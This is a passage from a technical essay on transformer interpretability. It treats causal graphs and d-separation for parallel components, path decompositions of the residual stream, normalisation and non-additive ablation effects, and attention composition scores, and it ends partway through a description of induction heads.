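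In the example, fixing s alone changes the correlation from 0.6 to −1, because only t still varies and it moves the two outputs in opposite directions. When s = 2, the pairs (a, b) are (3, 1) and (1, 3), so one output falls by as much as the other rises. Fixing t alone changes the correlation to +1, because s moves both outputs in the same direction. When t = 1, the pairs are (3, 1) and (−1, −3).

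If s and t remain uncorrelated under the condition, the correlation is (V − W)/(V + W), where V and W are the conditional variances of s and t. The table applies this formula to several conditions. The rows for the sign of s and for the probe assume that s and t are normally distributed with their original variances. The probe reads p = s + r, where r is other content in the stream that neither component uses. This content is also normally distributed, with variance 4/3, and is independent of s and t.

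| Held fixed | Remaining variance of s | Remaining variance of t | Correlation of a and b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| s | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| t | 4 | 0 | +1 |
| Whether s is positive | 1.45 | 1 | 0.18 |
| The probe reading p | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both s and t | 0 | 0 | Undefined |

Fixing p makes the two outputs independent, not just uncorrelated, even though p is an imperfect measure of only one of the two things the components share. The error in p happens to be the right size for the remaining influences of s and t to cancel. A more accurate probe would leave a negative correlation, and a less accurate one would leave a positive correlation. A researcher who saw only the independence might wrongly conclude that p captures everything the components share.

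Fixing one concept makes two components independent if that concept is all they have in common. For example, suppose the outputs are s + t and s + q, where q is a third independent number with variance 1. Their correlation is 0.8. With s fixed, one output varies only with t and the other only with q, so they are independent. Because both outputs still vary, this independence is informative, unlike the independence that comes from fixing the whole state.

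Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues give a criterion for telling these cases apart in *Factored space models* (2024). They start with a set of independent background variables. A variable's history, given some condition, is roughly the smallest set of background variables on which it still depends when the condition holds. Two variables are structurally independent if their histories don't overlap, and they prove that this is equivalent to statistical independence under every distribution that keeps the background variables independent. With s fixed, s + t and s + q are structurally independent because their histories are {t} and {q}. But s + t and s − t both have the history {t}, so they are not structurally independent. The independence given p is not structural either, because it would disappear if t had a different variance.

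Fixing a concept, probe or feature thus reliably makes two components independent only if it covers the whole overlap between them and what remains varies independently. This is hard to achieve in a residual stream because the features of natural text, such as topic, vocabulary and style, tend to vary together.

### Separation as a property of the wiring

The graphical claim doesn't depend on any dataset, as the probability-free version of d-separation from Zhang and colleagues makes clear. Each variable in their models has a private error term. To define when u and v are *semantically separated* given a set Z, they imagine an experimenter who follows these steps:

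1. Start with values of the private terms that give u some value α and give every variable in Z its required value.
2. Change u to a new value β. The only private terms that may change are those of u and its unblocked ancestors, which are variables outside Z with a directed path to u that avoids Z.
3. If the change disturbed a variable in Z, restore it by adjusting its own private term or those of its unblocked ancestors. If the repair disturbs another variable in Z, repair that one in turn.
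4. Stop when u equals β and every variable in Z is back at its required value. The number of steps has a limit that depends on the size of the graph.

Variables u and v are semantically separated given Z if v ends at its original value for every choice of functions, starting values and permitted repairs. The main theorem is that two distinct variables outside Z are semantically separated given Z exactly when Z d-separates them.

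The proof has two directions. If the graph contains an open path, Zhang and colleagues choose functions that carry a value along it. For two children of an unfixed common cause, each child copies the cause, so changing the cause changes both. In the other direction, if v has changed, they trace the change back through its parents to a private term that the experimenter altered. That term belongs either to an ancestor shared with u or to an ancestor that the experimenter adjusted to repair a variable in Z. In both cases, the graph has an open path.

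In the running example, let u be a, let v be b, and let Z contain both s and t. All of a's parents are then in Z, so only a's own private term may change. Changing it does not affect s or t, and therefore does not affect b, so a and b are separated. If Z contains only s, t is an unblocked ancestor of a. Starting from text 1, the experimenter can raise t from 1 to 2 while s stays at 2. This raises a from 3 to 4 and lowers b from 1 to 0, so a and b are not separated. They move in opposite directions, consistent with the correlation of −1.

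A transformer's components have no private terms, so once s and t are fixed, a is constant in an ordinary forward pass. This separation still has content because an intervention can supply the missing term. We can write a = s + t + e, where e is 0 in an ordinary run and takes another value when a researcher edits the component's output. Semantic separation then implies that no edit to a changes b, which is the interventional claim. The implication holds for every network with the same wiring, whatever its weights.

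A lack of separation is a weaker finding. It means that some functions on the graph would carry a change from u to v, but the trained functions may not. If b did not depend on t after training, then with s fixed no change to a could reach b, even though the graph has an arrow from t to b.

Zhang and colleagues also use the theorem to test graphs. If a graph d-separates u and v but a permitted change to u alters v, the graph is wrong. For example, suppose a graph shows Gemma 2's heads as parallel but defines each head's contribution to the stream as its value after the second normalisation. Zeroing one head rescales the others' contributions without changing the stream that the heads read, so the graph would fail the test.

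### Fixing a later state

The residual stream after a layer is a collider for the layer's parallel components, so holding it fixed can make independent outputs correlated. Suppose two components each output 0 or 1 along the same direction, and all four combinations are equally common. Among texts where the outputs sum to 1, one component outputs 1 and the other outputs 0, so their correlation is −1.

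In the running example, a + b equals 2s, so fixing the sum of the outputs is the same as fixing s. It also changes the correlation from 0.6 to −1.

Fixing the sum of independent outputs makes them correlated, but the correlation weakens as more components contribute to the sum. For two independent, normally distributed outputs with variances 4 and 1, the correlation is −1 if nothing else contributes. It is about −0.27 if other components add independent contributions with a combined variance of 5, and about −0.02 if that variance is 95. This correlation is most likely to matter when a few components dominate some direction in the stream, as may happen with the direction that favours a particular answer.

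Selecting texts by the model's behaviour has a similar effect, because the behaviour is a descendant of the collider. If the same two outputs are the only contributions to the correct answer's score, and a researcher keeps only the texts where that score is positive, the correlation between the outputs is about −0.39. A study that uses only prompts the model answers correctly can therefore find components that seem to compensate for one another, one strong where the other is weak, even when no mechanism in the model links them.

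Holding both the earlier and the later stream fixed opens the path from a through the later stream to b, so a and b are not d-separated. In the terms of semantic separation, an experimenter who adds 1 to a's output can restore the later stream by subtracting 1 from b's. But a and b are still independent in ordinary forward passes, because fixing the earlier stream already makes both outputs constant.

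### Deterministic components and faithfulness

This conflict illustrates a general objection to using causal graphs for deterministic systems. Much of causal inference assumes faithfulness, which means that there are no independencies beyond those the graph implies, and transformers violate this assumption.

Faithfulness can fail through cancellation or determinism. If s and t were normally distributed with equal variances, a and b would be independent although they share both parents. Such cancellations are exceptional, at least in networks of yes-or-no variables. *On the Independencies Hidden in the Structure of a Probabilistic Logic Program* (2023) explains that Christopher Meek proved that the probability settings that violate faithfulness have measure zero, so almost all settings satisfy it. Meek's theorem doesn't show that failures from determinism are rare, because all the probabilities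 of a deterministic variable are 0 or 1, and such settings themselves have measure zero. *From probability to causality in probabilistic logic programming* (2026) gives the chain A → B → C, where A determines B. Once A is fixed, B is constant and therefore independent of C, despite the arrow between them.

In an example from Shachter, a contest awards a prize if two fair coins match. Either coin alone gives no information about the prize, but together they determine it. Similarly, a neuron that fires when two equally common features are both present or both absent could seem unrelated to each of them in a pairwise analysis.

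Dan Geiger, Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl extended d-separation to deterministic variables in 1990 and called the result D-separation. In Shachter's version, a conditioning set Z determines a deterministic variable if it determines all of that variable's parents, and this rule is applied repeatedly down the graph. Z blocks a path if it determines any non-collider on the path, including either endpoint. This resolves the conflict over the earlier and later streams, because the earlier stream determines a and b and so blocks the path between them.

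The D-separation criterion also covers fixing the input text instead of the residual stream. *Exploiting Functional Dependencies in Qualitative Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013) describes two variables with a common parent w. Fixing another variable, z, doesn't d-separate them, but it does D-separate them if w is a deterministic function of z. Here z corresponds to the input tokens, w to the residual stream, and the two children to parallel heads. *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models* (2026) proves three formulations of D-separation equivalent for structural causal models.

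Garrabrant and colleagues argue that in some cases no causal graph has d-separations that match all the independencies. For example, let X be a list of numbers, Y their mean, and Z the mean plus some noise. Z is independent of X given Y, and independent of Y given X. If both independencies were d-separations in some graph, the rules of d-separation would imply that Z is independent of X and Y together, which is false.

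Shachter's definition of D-separation covers this example, although they say it doesn't, because X determines Y, and Y is an endpoint of the path to Z. But D-separation does miss an independence in the running example. Fixing s and a also fixes t, since t = a − s, and so fixes b. D-separation follows arrows only from parents to children, so its rules still allow b to vary. Shachter's theorem remains correct, because it concerns independencies that hold for every function compatible with the graph, and this one depends on the particular sum that a computes. Structural independence uses the actual functions, so it accounts for b being constant.

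The objection is serious for anyone trying to infer a model's causal graph from recorded activations. The PC algorithm, a standard method for inferring causal graphs, removes the link between two variables if it finds a condition that makes them independent. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) notes that the algorithm is unsound when some relationships are deterministic. In a transformer, fixing the input text makes any two components independent, even a head and a later MLP that depends on it, so the algorithm could remove links that exist. Faithfulness matters much less when the graph comes from the model's code, because it isn't needed to infer independence in the data from separation in the graph, or to predict that intervening on one parallel component leaves the others unchanged.

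## Splitting the shared state into a sum of paths

A layer's components give the same outputs for a given residual stream value, however that value arose. But researchers usually want to know how it arose, so that they can trace a model's answer back to particular heads and neurons. Because the stream is a running sum, they can replace it in the causal graph with the terms that were added to form it. Under certain conditions, the model's output then becomes a sum with one term for each path from the input.

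### The stream or its writers as nodes

Suppose a neuron reads a stream that is the sum of an embedding e, a head's output u and an earlier MLP's output v. If the stream is a node, the neuron has one parent, x = e + u + v. Replacing x with this sum in the neuron's equation gives the neuron three parents. Doing this throughout a model gives each component that reads the stream an arrow from every component that wrote to it earlier. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, use this kind of graph for GPT-2 small, where 144 heads, 12 MLPs and the embeddings are all parents of the logits. Heads in the same layer are still parallel, but they have many common causes instead of one.

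The choice of graph depends on the intervention. If a researcher replaces the whole residual vector at some depth, the stream should be a node, because everything that reads it there gets the replacement. If the researcher changes one component's contribution, the writers should be nodes. Making the writers nodes also lets the researcher change a single arrow. For example, Hanna and colleagues altered what the layer 10 MLP sent to the logits without altering what it sent to layer 11. A stream node can't represent this, because all its children receive the same value.

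A graph can include both the stream and its writers if the arrows run from the writers to the stream and from the stream to the readers. Adding arrows straight from the writers to the readers would count the same influence twice. Suppose the vectors are single numbers and the stream x is the sum of e = 2, u = 3 and v = 0. A neuron that reads the stream with weight 1 receives 5, but adding up both sets of arrows gives 10. The extra arrows also imply that changing u affects the neuron even while an intervention holds x at 5, which is false. Similarly, if a regression uses the stream and all its summands as predictors, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit equally well, because the stream is the exact sum of the other predictors.

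### Paths through one and two attention layers

Elhage and colleagues derived the path decomposition for small models with attention layers but no MLPs. We can leave out biases and, for now, normalisation. Write eⱼ for the embedding of the token at position j, U for the unembedding matrix, and Wₕ = OₕVₕ for the product of head h's output and value matrices. This product describes what the head copies and where in the stream it writes the copy. A one-layer model computes

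logitsᵢ = U(eᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ Wₕ eⱼ) = U eᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ U Wₕ eⱼ.

The term U eᵢ is the direct path from the current token to the prediction. It depends on no other token, so it can only represent which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". In each head's term, the attention weight links an earlier token to the current one, and the matrix U Wₕ links that earlier token to the prediction.

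This division prevents a head from treating every combination of three tokens separately. Elhage and colleagues point out that if a head makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in", and "bay" more likely after "keep … at", it must also favour "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". They often found such errors in their models' weights.

In a two-layer model, let h stand for a first-layer head and m for a second-layer head. The stream after the first layer is

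yₖ = eₖ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aʰₖⱼ Wₕ eⱼ,

and the model's output is

logitsᵢ = U(yᵢ + Σₘ Σₖ Aᵐᵢₖ Wₘ yₖ).

Substituting the expression for y in both places and multiplying out gives four kinds of path. The last column gives the number of paths of each kind for 12 heads per layer, counting each head as one unit across all positions.

| Path | Term | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | U eᵢ | 1 |
| Through a first-layer head | Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ U Wₕ eⱼ | 12 |
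| Through a second-layer head | Σⱼ Aᵐᵢⱼ U Wₘ eⱼ | 12 |
| Through h and then m | Σₖ Σⱼ Aᵐᵢₖ Aʰₖⱼ U Wₘ Wₕ eⱼ | 144 |

Elhage and colleagues call a pair of heads in the last row a virtual attention head, because it has its own attention pattern and its own matrix, WₘWₕ. For example, if both heads attend to the previous token, the pair copies information from two tokens back.

WₘWₕ expands to Oₘ(VₘOₕ)Vₕ. The middle factor, VₘOₕ, is an example of virtual weights, the product of a later component's input matrix and an earlier component's output matrix. Virtual weights measure how much of the earlier component's output the later one can read. A neuron with input row g has virtual weights gOₕ from head h.

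Virtual weights can be zero even where the graph has an arrow. If a head writes only along the direction (1, 0), a neuron with input row (2, 3) reads the head's output with weight 2, while a neuron with input row (0, 3) reads it with weight 0. Because each head reads and writes only a small part of the stream's space, many pairs of heads could have virtual weights of zero between them.

The number of paths grows much faster than the number of components. With n heads in each of L layers, there are (1 + n)ᴸ paths, since a path can pass through any one head in each layer or skip the layer. Twelve layers of 12 heads give about 23 trillion paths, but the final stream is the sum of only 145 vectors (the embedding and 144 head outputs). Researchers can list each component's contribution to the final stream, but not every path.

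### When the terms predict an intervention

The decomposition holds exactly on any text if it uses the attention weights that the model computes on that text. Predicting the effect of changing a component from these terms is harder. For arbitrary changes, the prediction is exact if the attention patterns and normalisation scales stay fixed and every component that reads the stream is otherwise linear.

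Attention patterns normally change when the stream changes, because the model computes them from products of queries and keys. Elhage and colleagues therefore describe running the model twice. The first run records the attention patterns, and the second reuses them whatever the stream contains. In the second run, the logits of an attention-only model without normalisation are a linear function of the input tokens.

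The sum of paths can't be extended through an MLP in the same way because its neurons are nonlinear. Suppose a neuron's activity is max(0, z), and two earlier components contribute 2 and −1 to z. The activity is 1, but applying the function to each contribution separately and adding the results gives 2. Both components still have paths through the neuron, but the sum no longer has a separate term for each path.

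Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, give an example with two layer functions, f₀ and f₁. The network has four paths from its input to its output, and they give each path its own copy of the input:

f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀.

When all four copies are equal, this is the original network. Copies x₃ and x₂ enter f₁ together, so the output is a function of four paths but not a sum of four path terms. A researcher can still intervene on one path at a time by changing only its copy, even when the effects don't add.

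Path terms are still useful in models with MLPs, but only between nonlinear steps. In a model with one attention layer followed by an MLP, the input to a neuron with input row g is

g · eᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ g · Wₕ eⱼ.

This shows how much each token pushes the neuron up or down, both directly and through each head. The neuron's activity is then the starting point for new paths. In the last MLP, each neuron's direct contribution to the logits is its activity times a fixed vector, apart from the final normalisation.

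Linearity is sufficient but not necessary. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, compare a component with its bypass, which is everything that reaches the output around it, including the other heads in its layer. They give each of these its value from either a clean prompt or a corrupted version of it, which makes four combinations. If Y is a score computed from the output, the interaction is

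Y(both clean) − Y(only the component clean) − Y(only the bypass clean) + Y(both corrupted).

This is zero if the two effects add. So nonlinear readers are harmless if none of them combines information from the component with information from the bypass.

Tracr, a tool that compiles programs into transformers, largely ensures this by storing each program variable in its own part of the stream. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that every interaction was below 10⁻⁵ in 99 of 129 Tracr programs. Trained transformers don't have to keep variables separate, so methods that work on compiled models may not work on them.

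### Normalisation before reading

Normalisation divides the whole stream at a position by one number, which connects all the path terms there. Elhage and colleagues describe this division as a variable reweighting of the paths that pass through it. They add that paths through different sets of layers aren't easy to compare, because each layer has its own scale.

Suppose the final stream, after subtracting the mean, is (4, −4), and one head contributed (2, −2) of it. The standard deviation is 4, so the normalised stream is (1, −1), and the head appears to contribute (0.5, −0.5), or half of it. But without the head, the stream would be (2, −2), with a standard deviation of 2, so removing the head leaves the normalised stream unchanged at (1, −1).

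*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) measured this error in GPT-2 small. Using 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, it compared two estimates of each head's direct effect on the logit of the correct next token. One estimate used the recorded scale, as the path decomposition does. The other used a scale recomputed after subtracting the head's output from the final stream. The average difference was 49% of the average size of the recomputed effect.

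They also made versions of all four GPT-2 models without this nonlinearity, building on *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024). They replaced the standard deviation with a fixed average in one normalisation step at a time, fine-tuning the model after each replacement. On a filtered test set, the final models' loss was about 0.03 to 0.1 higher than that of the best model with normalisation. The error in the smallest model's direct effects fell to zero, as the algebra requires. The error was 58% in a control model that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept normalisation.

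Removing normalisation also disabled some neurons in the last MLP whose own paths barely affect the prediction. These "confidence neurons" have large output weights but shift all the logits by nearly the same amount, which leaves the softmax output almost unchanged. They affect the prediction through the normalisation scale, which changes every other component's contribution, so ranking neurons by their path terms would miss them. Baroni and colleagues replaced the activity of each of three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium with its average. This raised the loss in the original model but had no effect in the version without normalisation.

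Attention patterns and MLPs still respond nonlinearly in a model without normalisation, so an exact account of direct effects there doesn't give an exact account of total effects. Baroni and colleagues also tested attribution patching, which uses the output's gradient to estimate the effect of replacing an activation, in effect treating the rest of the model as linear. On 480 prompts, it was no more accurate in the model without normalisation than in the model with it.

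### Terms that vary together or cancel

Even when the terms add exactly, they aren't independent. In the two-layer model with 12 heads per layer, each first-layer head appears in 13 of the 169 terms, one for the head alone and one for its composition with each second-layer head, so ablating it removes all 13 from the sum.

When terms are dependent, we also can't divide the variance of the output neatly among them. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariance of every pair. In the earlier example, a = s + t and b = s − t each had variance 5, and their covariance was 3. A reader that adds them receives 2s, with variance 5 + 5 + 6 = 16. A reader that subtracts b from a receives 2t, with variance 5 + 5 − 6 = 4. The variances of a and b alone therefore don't determine the variance of the reader's input.

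Large terms can also nearly cancel. Suppose z is 1 on half of all texts and −1 on the other half, and two heads contribute 6z and −5z to a logit. Their variances are 36 and 25 and their covariance is −30, so the variance of their sum is 36 + 25 − 60 = 1. When z is 1, removing the first head lowers the logit by 6, removing the second raises it by 5, and removing both lowers it by 1. The two separate effects sum to the joint effect, so cancellation doesn't imply an interaction.

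Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons in trained models delete information from the stream by reading it and writing back its negative. This could produce cancellation, because the original write and its deletion would be two large terms of opposite sign. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues treat sets of paths that approximately cancel as unimportant, but warn that this may hold only on the texts they tested.

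A small term can also be misleading. Elhage and colleagues compare the one-layer decomposition to a regression with correlated predictors. A head may give a token no weight because another head already attends to it and does the same job. The weights then reflect how training divided the work between the heads, which might differ in another training run.

### Two tests of the decomposition

Elhage and colleagues wanted to know how much their two-layer model relied on virtual attention heads. These have no activations of their own to set to zero, so the researchers devised an algorithm that admits longer paths one step at a time:

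1. Run the model and save every attention pattern.
2. Run it again with those patterns imposed. Save each head's output, but add zero to the stream in its place. The loss now reflects the direct path alone.
3. Run it again with the same patterns. Let each head compute and save a new output, but add its saved output from the previous run to the stream. Record the loss.
4. Repeat step 3 until the longest paths are included.

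In step 2, every head reads only the embeddings, so its saved output contains no contribution from another head. When step 3 adds these outputs to the stream, the logits include the direct path and all paths through a single head. The second-layer heads can now read the first-layer heads' outputs, so their new outputs include the paths through pairs of heads, which reach the logits in the next run. The change in loss from one run to the next is the marginal effect of the added paths.

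In the ablation, virtual heads had only a small marginal effect. Among the paths through a single head, those through second-layer heads mattered more than those through first-layer heads. Elhage and colleagues had already seen little sign of virtual heads in a diagram based on the weights. They later corrected the diagram because a software bug had hidden some of the interaction between heads. The bug affected only that diagram, not the ablation result.

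The test keeps the attention patterns fixed, so it covers only what heads copy. A first-layer head that changes where later heads attend could matter a lot without affecting the result. Loss is also not linear in the logits, so the measured importance of virtual heads depends partly on their being added last. Elhage and colleagues speculated that virtual heads may matter more in larger models, which have many more of them.

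Hanna and colleagues tested additivity among parallel neurons. They prompted GPT-2 small with texts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where a sensible continuation is a number above 32. The MLP in layer 10 was important to this task and acted mostly through its direct path to the logits. They replaced the direct contribution of each of its 3,072 neurons with that neuron's contribution on a matching text whose first year ended in 01, and most replacements had almost no effect.

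None of the neurons could compute "greater than" alone, because a neuron's activity only scales a fixed pattern of support for different years, and the correct pattern changes with the starting year. The summed direct effects of the ten most important neurons roughly favoured years after the starting year. The researchers report that replacing the direct contributions of all ten neurons together gave results identical to this sum.

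The path decomposition predicts this agreement. The neurons' outputs add linearly, and the only nonlinear step between them and the logits is the final normalisation. Replacing ten of the 3,072 neurons probably changes the normalisation's scale very little. The experiment doesn't test whether the neurons' effects would still add if their changed outputs also reached the attention heads and MLP in layer 11.

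### Non-additive effects in trained models

Studies of total effects find larger departures from additivity. Many use a task called indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small gives "Mary" a higher logit than "John", largely because of a circuit of 26 heads. The usual score is the logit of the correct name minus that of the other name.

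Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured the effect of a head in layer 9 that copies the correct name. Inserting its clean output into a run on a corrupted prompt with no repeated name raised the score by 2.58. Inserting its corrupted output into an otherwise clean run lowered the score by only 0.29. If the head's contribution were added independently to everything else, the two changes would be equal in size.

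The size of the interaction depends on how different the two prompts are. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that it is at most the product of the change in the component's output, the change in its bypass, and the curvature of the rest of the model. They also ranked all the heads in GPT-2 small by both of the measures above. On a task where the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two rankings correlated at 0.996. For the name task with the corrupted prompts described above, the correlation was 0.51, and in GPT-2 Medium it was 0.15. An additive account can therefore be accurate for small changes to a prompt but poor for larger ones in the same model.

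Adding separate effects can overestimate or underestimate a joint effect. In GPT-2 small, ablating the 26 circuit heads lowered the score by 4.75, and ablating the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. These effects added up to 6.19, but ablating all 144 heads together lowered the score by only 3.68. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) found the opposite error for eleven heads, the main name-copying heads and their backups. Their separate effects added up to 0.67, but ablating them together lowered the score by 1.30. For a random set of eleven heads, the separate effects added up to approximately the joint effect.

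In *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026), an additive model still explained about 75% of the variance in the effects of ablating different numbers of heads from several groups. But the effect of removing both the name-copying heads and the heads that oppose them differed from the additive prediction by 1.83 logits. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026), three heads had almost no measurable effect when patched one at a time but contributed substantially in pairs. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) also found interactions between heads and MLPs in a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

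Most of these results don't isolate parallel components. The name-copying heads and their backups are spread over layers 9 to 11, so ablating one can change what another reads. Two parallel heads can interact only through something that depends on both their outputs. Suppose each contributes 1 to the input z of a later neuron whose activity is max(0, z − 1.5). With both heads present, the activity is 0.5. Removing either head lowers it to 0, and so does removing both, so the joint effect is 0.5 rather than the sum of the two separate effects.

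## How query, key and value inputs make effects interact

A neuron with a threshold makes the effects of two parallel heads interact because it responds nonlinearly to the sum of their outputs. A later attention head can also multiply one output by the other. Elhage and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an earlier component can affect such a head. In query composition, the component's output changes the query, which is compared with the key at each position. In key composition it changes those keys, and in value composition it changes the information the head copies. The multiplication happens in the attention score, which is computed from the dot product of a query and a key.

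### Cross terms in the attention score

Leaving out normalisation and the constant by which most models divide, a head's score for attending from position i to position j is

sᵢⱼ = (Qxᵢ) · (Kxⱼ).

Both residual vectors are sums over earlier writers. If xᵢ = Σₙ uₙ and xⱼ = Σₚ wₚ, the score becomes

sᵢⱼ = Σₙ Σₚ (Quₙ) · (Kwₚ),

with one term for every pair of a writer at i and a writer at j. A head in the last layer of GPT-2 small has 144 writers on each side (132 heads, 11 MLPs and the embeddings), so each of its scores is a sum of 20,736 terms.

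A small case shows why this matters for parallel components. Let A and B be two heads in the same layer, and let the queries and keys of a later head be single numbers. The later head's query at i is 1 + 2, where A wrote the 2 and the rest of the stream supplies the 1. Its key at j is 1 + 3, where B wrote the 3. The score is

(1 + 2) × (1 + 3) = 1 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 12.

Removing A lowers the score by 8, from 12 to 1 × 4 = 4. Removing B lowers it by 9, to 3 × 1 = 3. Removing both lowers it by 11, to 1, although the separate effects add up to 17. The difference of 6 is the cross term, 2 × 3. It exists only while both A and B are present, so each single removal deletes it, and adding the two effects counts it twice.

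A and B are still parallel, because removing A doesn't change the 3 that B writes, and the two remain independent given their shared state. The interaction comes from the later head's equation, which doesn't determine how to divide the 6 between them. An equal split would credit A with 5 and B with 6, which add up to the correct total of 11, but neither number is the effect of removing that component from the intact model.

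The same thing can happen with a single component that writes at both positions. If one head wrote both the 2 and the 3, multiplying its output by c would give a score of 1 + 5c + 6c². Removing the head lowers the score by 11, but the slope at c = 1 is 17, so a gradient-based estimate of the effect would be more than 50% too high.

Tan and colleagues derive an approximation that covers any smooth downstream computation. If two small changes δ₁ and δ₂ reach the same input of a component, their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects by about

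δ₁ᵀ H δ₂,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the task score with respect to that input. To apply this to the example, we can treat the query and key as one input with two entries. The second derivatives of query × key are 1 between the two entries and 0 elsewhere, so the changes (−2, 0) and (0, −3) give an interaction of 6. The formula is exact here because a product of two numbers has no higher-order terms. Tan and colleagues conclude that one can't always reduce the relevance of pathways to an independent score for each edge of the graph.

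### Competition between positions

The softmax that turns scores into attention weights is a second source of interaction. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the weights unchanged, so only differences between scores matter. Suppose the head in the example can attend to j or one other position, k, where B wrote nothing and the key is 1.

| Components present | Score for j | Score for k | Weight on j |
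|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 12 | 3 | 0.9999 |
| B only | 4 | 1 | 0.953 |
| A only | 3 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

With B present, removing A reduces the score for j by two thirds but barely changes the weight, because j still scores much higher than the other key. Without B, the two keys have equal scores, and removing A has no effect on the weights. A researcher who ablated A alone, or ablated it after B, would conclude that A hardly affects where the head attends.

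Effects can interact through the softmax even when the score has no cross term. Suppose a head can attend only to positions j and k, and two components write to the key at j, each adding 3 to a score that would otherwise be 0. The score for k is 0. Removing either component lowers the weight on j by 0.045, from 0.998 to 0.953, but removing both lowers it by 0.498. Elhage and colleagues warn that the same saturation can mislead gradient-based attribution. When a head puts almost all its weight on one position, a small change to the key there has almost no effect, so the method assigns little importance to whatever produced the key.

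Positions compete for attention weight, so a component can also affect attention to a position j where it wrote nothing. If it raises the score for another position k, it takes weight away from j.

### Values and virtual heads

Value composition is simpler because contributions to a head's values add together once the attention pattern is fixed. Two heads joined in this way act as one virtual head, whose attention pattern is the matrix product of their patterns. If the later head puts weight 0.9 on position k, and the earlier head at k puts weight 0.8 on position j, the virtual head moves information from j through k with weight 0.72.

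Elhage and colleagues point out that this lets a model build attention patterns such as attending to the subject of the previous clause. They also suggest that virtual heads suit small tasks that don't justify a whole head, such as tracking whether a text is in the first or third person. Query and key composition don't reduce to a virtual head, because they change the attention pattern.

When the attention pattern can change, values also interact with queries and keys, because the head multiplies each value by its attention weight. In the example with A and B, suppose a third component C writes 4 to the value at j, and the value at k is 0. The head's result is then about 4. Removing B halves the weight on j and lowers the result by 2, and removing C lowers it by 4, but removing both lowers it by 4, not 6. A single component can affect both the key and the value at j, because the key and value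 matrices read the same residual vector.

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) compares a head's output on a particular text with a prediction from average attention, then splits the difference into a part due to unusual attention weights and a part due to unusual values. In Pythia models of three sizes, replacing every head with its corpus average early in training did not raise the loss. It began to do so around the time the models learned induction, when attention weights also became correlated with the values they carried. The two parts add up to the full difference, but they do not separate its causes, because one earlier component can change both the weights and the values.

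### Composition scores

To find out which heads are wired to affect which others, Elhage and colleagues compute three scores from the weights alone. For an earlier head h and a later head m, let Wₕ = OₕVₕ and Wₘ = OₘVₘ as before, and let Sₘ = QₘᵀKₘ, so that the later head's attention score is xᵢᵀSₘxⱼ. The scores are

- query composition: ‖SₘᵀWₕ‖ / (‖Sₘ‖ ‖Wₕ‖)
- key composition: ‖SₘWₕ‖ / (‖Sₘ‖ ‖Wₕ‖)
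- value composition: ‖WₘWₕ‖ / (‖Wₘ‖ ‖Wₕ‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A score of 0 means that the later head can't read anything the earlier one writes by that route, and no score can exceed 1.

Unrelated heads still overlap a little by chance, so Elhage and colleagues subtract the average score of random matrices of the same shapes. If we rotate one of the two matrices at random, the average squared score is 1/d, where d is the length of the residual vector. GPT-2 small has d = 768, so a typical chance score is about 0.036.

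*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) objects that a few strong directions can dominate the score. Suppose a later head reads one direction with weight 10 and another with weight 1. If an earlier head writes only along the second direction, the later head reads everything the earlier head writes, yet the score is only 1/√101, or about 0.10. If the earlier head wrote along the first direction instead, the score would be 0.995. The paper adds that preprocessing that simplifies the weights changes the scores substantially.

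Their alternative, the projection kernel, ignores the strength of each direction and measures how much the space one head writes to overlaps the space another reads from. In the simplest case, the kernel is the number of dimensions the two spaces share. In a two-layer attention-only model, the kernel was high for two head pairs they expected to compose, but the key-composition score was high for only one of them.

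Across all pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, the two measures agree well, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlations fall to between −0.25 and 0.19. Part of this fall is probably a selection effect like those colliders produce, because a pair that is low on one measure stays in the sample only if it is high on the other. But researchers use the top of the ranking, where the choice of measure matters.

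Neither measure shows whether a connection is active on real text, since that depends on what the earlier head writes and where the later head attends. Both measures are also unsigned, so they don't show whether a head attracts or repels attention.

The query and key scores also don't show whether two parallel components have a cross term. Suppose a later head matches two directions, each with itself, so that Sₘ is the 2 × 2 identity matrix. Component A writes along (1, 0) and component B along (0, 1). The query score for A and the key score for B are both high, at 0.71, but the cross term is zero because (1, 0) · (0, 1) = 0. Calculating the cross term requires the product of A's matrix, Sₘ and B's matrix.

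### The induction head

The best-known case of key composition is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues described in 2021 in two-layer attention-only models. An induction head continues repeated sequences. If a text contains "Mr Dursley" and later "Mr", the head raises the logit of "Dursley". Treating each word as one token, the mechanism has four steps:

1. At "Dursley", a previous-token head in the first layer attends to "Mr" and writes information about it into the stream.
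2. At the second "Mr", the induction head in the second layer forms a query from the current token.
3. The key at "Dursley" contains the information that "Mr" came before, so it matches the query.
4. The induction head copies "Dursley" from that position and raises its logit.

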